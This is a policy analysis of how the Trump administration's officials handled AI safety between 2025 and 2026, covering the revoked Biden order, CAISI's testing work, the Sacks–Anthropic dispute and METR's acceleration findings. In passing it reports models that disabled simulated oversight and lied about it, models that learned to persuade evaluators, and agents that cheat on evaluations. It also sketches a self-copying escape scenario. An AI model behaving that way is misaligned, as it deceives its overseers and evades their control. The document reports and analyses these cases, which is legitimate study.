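# US officials and AI safety since 2025: how their positions shifted and whether their views on misalignment can change

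## The officials, the risks and the policies in question

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the safety of artificial intelligence. Presidents have made policy through executive orders, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, purchasing rules and agreements with AI companies, all of which a new administration can change quickly. After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump dropped the AI safety policy of his predecessor, Joe Biden. In 2026 his administration brought back government testing of new models and signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, but its leaders continued to dismiss the fear that AI could escape human control.

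Some accounts describe these officials as opponents of AI safety, and others describe them as converts to it. Both labels group together dangers that have little in common and fail to distinguish between what an official thinks, says and does.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse occurs when people use AI to do harm. For example, a criminal might have a model search a hospital's software for a security flaw and then write code to exploit it. The model is doing what its user wants. This danger is well documented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations. It also cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less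 direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned a different task from the one they meant to teach, but its good performance in training had hidden this. In a more troubling case, systems trained on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

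The outcome feared from severe misalignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This remains hypothetical. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its servers, and the system, pursuing an aim nobody gave it, copies itself to computers elsewhere and hides the copies. When the engineers switch off the original, the copies keep running. According to Bengio and colleagues, such a scenario requires three conditions: the system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access to do harm.

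Models have shown parts of this behaviour in laboratory tests. Some that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time could not cause a real loss of control, though the relevant capabilities were improving. Experts disagree widely about the future. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

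Definitions of loss of control also differ. For Bengio and colleagues, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It covers any risk from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. An official who calls loss of control science fiction may be thinking only of the most extreme version.

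An official can therefore take misuse seriously and dismiss loss of control without contradiction. Misuse involves a human enemy, and governments already employ spies, police and soldiers to deal with those. To take loss of control seriously, an official has to believe that three separate conditions will hold at once, on a question that divides experts. The remedies also conflict. Washington can respond to foreign hackers by giving the best models to American defenders first, while continuing to race China. But racing makes things worse if developers cannot tell what their own models will do.

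Misalignment falls somewhere in between. An official can accept that models misbehave but see this as an ordinary product defect, which the manufacturer has strong commercial reasons to fix. Bengio and colleagues are less confident in that incentive, because the harm often falls on third parties and a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

### The policy in force in January 2025

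Biden's policy covered all of these dangers together, including loss of control. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", roughly what people now call a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The definition covered models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

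The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report regularly to the government. They had to disclose their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government had written guidance for those tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication. The reporting duty provisionally applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

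Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Trump's technology advisers criticised what they saw as Biden's burdensome safety efforts and "licensing regimes". Biden's reporting duty required companies to hand over their test results but, unlike a licence requirement, gave officials no power to hold back a release.

In the same week, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), tasked it with developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, working out how to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. Elizabeth Kelly became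 its first director, and NIST later named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. The institute was small. Goldman reports that Congress provided at most $10 million to set it up.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026.

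### What a government can do about AI

An executive order is the quickest instrument, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. It directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only if Congress has already granted the president the power to do so. Biden therefore based his reporting requirement for companies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence.

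Agency testing informs the government about a model without giving it authority over the model. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before their public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Goldman points out that much of this work depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

The government is a very large customer, so AI companies that want its procurement contracts have a reason to accept conditions that no law imposes on them. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that limited agencies to buying language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact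 Sheet* (2026).

Both presidents have used voluntary agreements. Biden obtained safety commitments from leading companies in July 2023, before his order, and Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Such agreements are quick to make, but a company can break one with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

Only Congress can pass statutes, which are the only instrument that reliably outlasts a president. The administration has asked for one. In January 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House subcommittee that companies needed "regulatory clarity and certainty" and that Congress had to provide it, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Framework Should Be Priority for Congress, Trump Adviser Says* (2026) reported. Trump proposed a legislative framework in March.

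### The officials

Donald Trump has been president since 20 January 2025, with JD Vance, a former investor and senator from Ohio, as vice president. The people in charge of AI under them have changed, which matters when comparing statements from different months.

David Sacks was the leading voice at the start. Trump named him, a Silicon Valley supporter and fundraiser, his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, and Fortune described him as close to Vance (*Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). Sacks was a special government employee, limited to 130 days of service, which he spread over more than a year. His term ended in March 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of volunteers from outside the government, so his statements since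 then are those of an outside adviser. Almost all of the panel's first 13 members were current or former heads of major technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*).

Kratsios, the other co-chair, has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy since March 2025. Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary since February 2025, oversees NIST and therefore the testing centre. He was still in office in December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

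Scott Bessent has been Treasury Secretary since January 2025. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) described his role in the administration's AI policy as central and long-standing, and by September 2026 he was a candidate for Sacks's old title. Kevin Hassett directs the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. On 13 November 2026, *Kevin Hassett expected to leave Trump administration, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report that he would leave within weeks, but he was still defending the administration on television on 29 November.

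Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutor in New York, arrived last, becoming Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026. On 4 October Trump chose him to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates federal work on AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The force's members include Vance, Bessent and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

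### Belief, stated position and policy

An official's private views and public statements on AI and the government's actions can all differ, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Speeches and interviews show an official's public position. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That was his public position that month, but he was addressing foreign governments and American companies, and politicians choose their words for the audience. Orders, contracts and budgets are the evidence for policy, and the budgets deserve as much attention as the orders. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, though Goldman cites a conservative think tank, the America First Policy Institute, that still judged the centre underfunded.

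Officials' beliefs are the hardest to establish. The evidence is mostly private accounts, such as leaks, recollections and what people in the room tell reporters. Most of these sources are anonymous, and many have a side in the dispute they describe. Conduct helps a little when it hurts the official politically, because few people accept that harm for a view they do not hold. But the same policy can follow from different beliefs. A government that tests models for hacking ability may be worried about hackers, rogue AI or bad publicity.

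The spring of 2026 shows how much the three can differ. The AI company Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. On 6 May Hassett said on Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order under which such models would be released only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". New drugs cannot be sold until the Food and Drug Administration approves them, so if Hassett meant the comparison literally, he was describing mandatory government approval. Wiles wrote the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

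Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center* reports that the order forbids mandatory licensing or preclearance, which Hassett's comparison had implied. Trump had put off signing an earlier version in May because he worried that a 90-day review would hold American companies back.

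*US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in late June Lutnick allowed companies and agencies to use Mythos after a government block, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". In practice, this departed from the voluntary scheme Trump had signed three and a half weeks earlier, since a cabinet secretary who decides whether a model may be released looks much more like Hassett's drug regulator.

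None of this shows what Hassett believed. He may have been giving his own opinion, describing one faction's draft or using a convenient analogy on live television. The administration was divided. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* relayed a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to stop them. Even if Hassett was sincere, his concern in that interview was with models that "could potentially create vulnerabilities", which is a fear of hackers that an official can hold without thinking about misalignment.

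## 2025: the Trump administration drops Biden's AI safety policy

### The January orders

Before the 2024 election, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Its platform instead offered AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" (quoted in The National, 2026). Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. In its opening section, he accused Biden's administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and attacked its diversity programmes and border policy. These reasons covered the whole list, and reasons specific to AI followed three days later.

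On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It is less than two pages long. Trump wrote that existing AI policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that the country needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Federal policy now aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "risk" does not appear in the text, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

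Revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, so Trump told his science adviser, Sacks and the national security adviser to review every resulting policy, regulation and other action and identify any that might stand in the way of AI dominance. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they could do so. The White House budget office got 60 days to rewrite two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The three advisers got 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July.

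The order did not close the AI Safety Institute or mention it by name. The institute's future depended on the review, and Lutnick did not announce a decision until June.

### Vance in Paris

Vance gave the fullest account of the new policy on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first of these summits, in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid regulation that could kill the industry, that AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that it would help workers without replacing them. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States then did not sign a joint statement backed by more than 60 nations.

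Vance's best-remembered line, about "hand-wringing", came in a passage about electricity. He complained that allied governments were driving reliable power off their grids, and said the future would belong to countries that built power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Taken at his word, he was ranking safety below growth, but he did not call the dangers imaginary.

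Vance closed his Paris speech with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said that such weapons, like AI, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse well but not misalignment, because a sword does not act on its own. Vance offered no argument in Paris against the fear of losing control of AI, and that argument came mostly from Sacks.

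### Layoffs, new wording and a new name

A week after the speech, the AI Safety Institute seemed about to disappear for reasons that had little to do with AI. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was pushing agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are recent hires with weak job protection. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported on 19 February that the planned firings at NIST would gut it. The same day, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risks, said in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) that about 500 jobs across NIST were threatened.

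The prediction did not come true, at least not in that form. On 4 March, Axios (2025) reported that DOGE had so far spared the institute, partly because of pushback from Congress. It also reported that xAI, Musk's AI company, had signed an agreement to work with the institute while DOGE was deciding whether to cut it.

Also in early March, NIST changed the terms on which outside scientists worked with the institute. They belonged to a consortium of more than 280 organisations that NIST had set up in 2023 to develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST sent members a revised research agreement and told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The publication attributed the change to the January order's language about ideological bias. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of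 science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the directive was reaching both government scientists and their partners.

The agreement governed the consortium's research and did not require the institute's own staff to stop testing models. Still, the edit went further than the stated reason required. Concern about political bias might explain removing "AI fairness", but "AI safety" also covers bioweapons, hacking and loss of control, which have little to do with left-wing ideology.

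On 3 June, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had long been an excuse for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that the centre would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Lutnick had seemed likely to protect the institute, since he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing in January, as Fortune (2025) noted when the layoffs were threatened.

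Carvao (2025), in a commentary for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, rightly called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick dismissed national security as a pretext and then made it the centre's main purpose. The task list that followed shows more clearly what he wanted. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and search foreign systems for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

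People who cared about AI safety disagreed over how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao argued that the new name marked a real change of priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. The task list supports both views, since it kept the hacking and weapons tests but dropped any mention of AI evading human control, which Biden's order had included.

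Kratsios rejected international governance of AI. Vance had been softer in Paris, asking for international rules that would foster the technology rather than strangle it. The positions are compatible, since a government can welcome favorable rules from its allies and still refuse a global regulator.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials defended these steps with four arguments, all of which Vance used in Paris: that regulation would slow innovation and growth, that America had to stay ahead of China, that safety policy had become a cover for censorship, and that large companies wanted regulation to hold back their rivals.

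He compared AI to the steam engine and said overregulation could stop a new industrial revolution before it started. His main evidence was an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States, which he credited to America's "open regulatory environment". By contrast, he said, small firms faced endless costs under the EU's privacy law, and some had simply blocked European users.

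This is weak evidence against Biden's policy. Biden's order had been in force for almost 15 months when Trump revoked it, so it was part of the environment Vance praised. The European laws he criticised deal with privacy and online content, and cost far more to obey than a duty to report test results. Trump later called the policy he had revoked an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order aimed at state AI laws. That is hard to reconcile with Vance's account of an industry making "unparalleled" investments in research at the time. A better argument would be that reporting duties tend to grow into licensing requirements and are easier to stop early. Vance came close to this when he warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

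Critics replied that testing helps the industry. Green-Lowe argued that the NIST cuts threatened the country's ability to develop "effective and responsible AI". Some companies evidently saw value in the institute too. xAI signed up with it during the layoffs, and in 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Their cooperation was voluntary, however, so it is little evidence of whether they would have welcomed Biden's compulsory reporting.

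The argument about China is better supported. In Paris, Vance spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that had stolen AI, used it for surveillance and propaganda, and sold subsidised cameras and 5G equipment to get inside other countries' networks. Kratsios (2026) told a House subcommittee that the United States held a comfortable lead over its closest competitors in 2020, but that by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly". He blamed the Biden years, but Biden did not sign his AI order until October 2023, so it can explain only a small part of the change.

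Officials used the rivalry with China as a reason to drop safety policy, but it also gave them a reason to keep CAISI's testers. A government in a race needs to know who is ahead, as the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) pointed out in 2026 when it argued for a bigger CAISI. Companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret, so officials need their own experts to judge how far American developers lead Chinese ones and whether a foreign model contains a backdoor. Lutnick evidently accepted some of this reasoning, because he gave the centre both jobs.

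The complaint about censorship began with real and embarrassing errors. Vance reminded his audience that image generators had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He also had a point about the scope of federal policy, since NIST's voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI risks referred to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. The July action plan recommended removing those references, along with references to climate change, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Officials could fairly say that "AI safety" had come to include questions on which the two parties disagree.

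Neither Vance's speech nor Lutnick's statement gives an example of the institute censoring anybody. On 7 March 2025 the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group allied with them, requested the institute's documents from the Biden years that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". Requesting records is a normal way to investigate a suspicion, but it suggests that the group did not yet have proof.

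Whitford described the opposite worry, that Republican priorities could now shape how government scientists study and evaluate powerful AI systems. Whitford also pointed out that tension between science and politics was not new at NIST. Britain shows that a government can drop the contested subjects without giving up much else. It declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation. By 2026 Britain was spending about eight times as much on its institute as the United States was on CAISI.

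The last of the four arguments was about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. Vance told the summit that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies already on top. He said leaders should ask who will benefit "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations". He promised not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students".

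Vance's suspicion fits Biden's order badly, though it is reasonable in general and economists have documented plenty of cases in other industries. The order's main reporting threshold was far above the computing that a student or small startup could afford, so the companies it burdened were the incumbents. The lower threshold for models trained on biological data could have caught smaller laboratories, but Vance did not mention it. He also did not name any company or any rule that a company had obtained.

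Companies can also gain influence without asking for regulation. Axios reported that xAI's agreement with the institute raised concerns about conflicts of interest, because Musk had a say in whether the institute survived and it was going to work with his company. Lutnick then made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

Unlike the other three arguments, the capture argument gives officials who accept it a reason to discount the evidence before looking at it. Most of the people who have studied frontier models closely work for the companies that build them. An official who treats their warnings as attempts to gain a market advantage may see a more alarming warning as just a stronger attempt.

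### What happened to testing

CAISI kept the August 2024 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models, so the record does not support some critics' claim that the government abandoned safety testing in 2025. According to MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated the agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. They had been voluntary under Biden too, since his reporting duty gave the institute no right to examine models.

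The best-known result of CAISI's first months was a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, in autumn 2025. Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on research and technology, praised it as a "strong report" on the national security implications and proposed a law to make the centre permanent. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* noted. That total does not show how many evaluations took place in 2025, or whether the pace changed after the renaming.

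The compulsory reporting under Biden's order did end on 20 January 2025. Officials could still ask for the same information, and companies with an agreement would often provide it, but a company without one could decline. The end of compulsory reporting was a larger loss than the change of name, though it attracted less attention.

The work also narrowed. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment could obviously include the risk that a model will act against its developers' wishes. The consortium of outside scientists dropped "safety" from its name that spring, and NIST announced that it would "continue some of its previous work".

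Even so, the administration did not drop misalignment entirely. The action plan asked CAISI to help make research on human control of AI a priority. The centre's research blog, which NIST hosts, has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. An agent that passes a test without doing the task is misaligned in a small, practical sense, and it also makes the measurements officials use to judge hacking ability less reliable. Testers working on "demonstrable risks" therefore encounter misalignment whether or not their instructions mention it.

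Kratsios was not eager for CAISI to become a large testing agency. In January 2026 he welcomed the replacement of the safety institute (Roll Call, 2026) and said the centre should concentrate on technical standards because that was what NIST was "really good at" (MeriTalk). Standards give companies methods for measuring or securing a system, but the government cannot learn from them what a particular new model can do. Kratsios did accept that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026).

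IFP put CAISI's funds for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, at about $15 million. Congress approved two-thirds of this in January 2026. The rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that a federal technology fund had set aside for the old institute before it was renamed. The centre therefore relied heavily on borrowed money in the last months of 2025.

IFP estimated the full cost of one technical expert at around $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million budget could have paid for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. IFP calculated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the administration had assigned to it would cost $84 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but it prepared that request before officials saw from Anthropic's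 Mythos what a frontier model could do to their computer networks.

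## 2025: why officials dismissed loss of control, and who disagreed

Sacks argued against fears of losing control of AI in a post on X on 9 August 2025, declaring that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which was a solid improvement but fell short of the wilder expectations. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the whole post with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

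### The August post

According to Sacks, doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expected the leading model to use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". Sacks thought the AI market looked like the opposite. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". Models were also specialising, some in coding and others in mathematics, and none was becoming the best at everything.

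He called the situation "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered, by his estimate, 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" and no single AI in charge.

Sacks's last premise was that AI still depended on people. He wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", and that somebody had to give them context, prompt them, check their output and repeat the process. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

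Sacks did describe an AI dystopia that he found plausible, in which companies and the state together use "Trust & Safety" work to censor people. He saw competition as protection against that too, since a government finds it harder to control five strong companies than one. This helps explain why safety rules looked dangerous to him. If they drove out smaller companies, they would create the concentration of power he feared.

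Sacks was more careful in the rest of the post than in its opening line. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. He was describing the summer of 2025 and did not claim to have proved a take-off impossible.

### Where the argument falls short

Sacks was arguing against an idea found in older writing on AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which took seriously the possibility that one project would pull far ahead of the rest. The fact that several companies have models of similar strength is some evidence against that possibility.

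Sacks's observations are much weaker evidence against the forecasts people were discussing in 2025. The best known was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April. They named it for the year in which they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly. For 2025, *AI 2027* predicted clumsy AI agents and rivals only months apart, which is roughly what Sacks observed. His evidence therefore could not show whether the scenario was wrong or on schedule.

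A loss of control does not require a single dominant model either. A system can have the capability, propensity and access that Bengio and colleagues described even if four others match it on benchmarks. If five companies train their models by similar methods, the models may well share the same faults. Srinivasan's balance-of-power argument assumes that each AI reliably serves the people on its side, which is the very point the two camps dispute.

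The premise about objectives has a similar gap. People did give models their tasks in 2025, but they had also set the goals of the coin-collecting agent and of the models that disabled simulated oversight. A model with no ambitions of its own can still be misaligned if its behaviour departs from its instructions. Sacks's point that people must check a model's output makes this more worrying, because some training methods have made models better at persuading the people who check.

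The August post is therefore a reasonable argument that no take-off was under way, but it contains almost nothing about whether models do what their developers intend.

### The charge against Anthropic

Two months later Sacks shifted from arguing about what AI could do to arguing about why people warned about it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He argued that people had to admit it was real before they could tame it. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

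On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Anthropic responded mostly by stressing how much it agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a statement that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties "want the same thing", which he described as AI that benefits Americans and an American lead in developing it (text in Crypto News Navigator). He agreed with Vance's recent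 comments on AI, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei also had a good answer to the complaint about startups, which was that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

None of these replies tried to show that loss of control was a real danger. This was probably sensible for a company that wanted to keep its government customers, but it kept the dispute focused on Anthropic's conduct rather than on AI.

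In November, Sacks widened the accusation. He claimed that public distrust of AI was not organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. He put its funding at $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that his list of backers included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In January 2026 he was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

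Some of this is true. Donors close to effective altruism have funded a good deal of AI safety research and advocacy, and Anthropic does lobby on regulation. Policymakers should consider both facts when deciding how much to trust a witness, but neither shows that the witness is wrong. A fire-door manufacturer profits when a city tightens its fire code, but the city still has to assess the risk of fire. The argument from motive also applies to everyone, including Sacks, who was a venture capitalist in an industry whose investors had plenty to gain from light regulation.

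Commercial motives explain some warnings better than others. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and no longer had a model to protect from competitors when he published *AI 2027*. Bengio is an academic. The group that produced the most important evidence of 2026 on self-improvement takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models.

### AI begins to speed up AI research

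That group is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. From mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

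The public part of the estimate relies heavily on an index of model capabilities. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models climbed the index before and after October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the difference, and that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. That implies Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the assistance, instead of twice its old pace.

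The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Progress is also easiest to measure on well-specified tasks. Readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust, too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

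Even so, the result surprised people who already worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.) Mowshowitz estimates that progress was several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He adds that the public models alone would suggest one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

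In August 2025 Sacks judged whether AI was improving itself by looking at benchmark scores and product releases. If self-improvement starts inside companies, on models they have not released, an official who relies on that evidence will be among the last to notice.

How far the process will go depends on whether the gains compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Under Anthropic's safety policy, "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its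 overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

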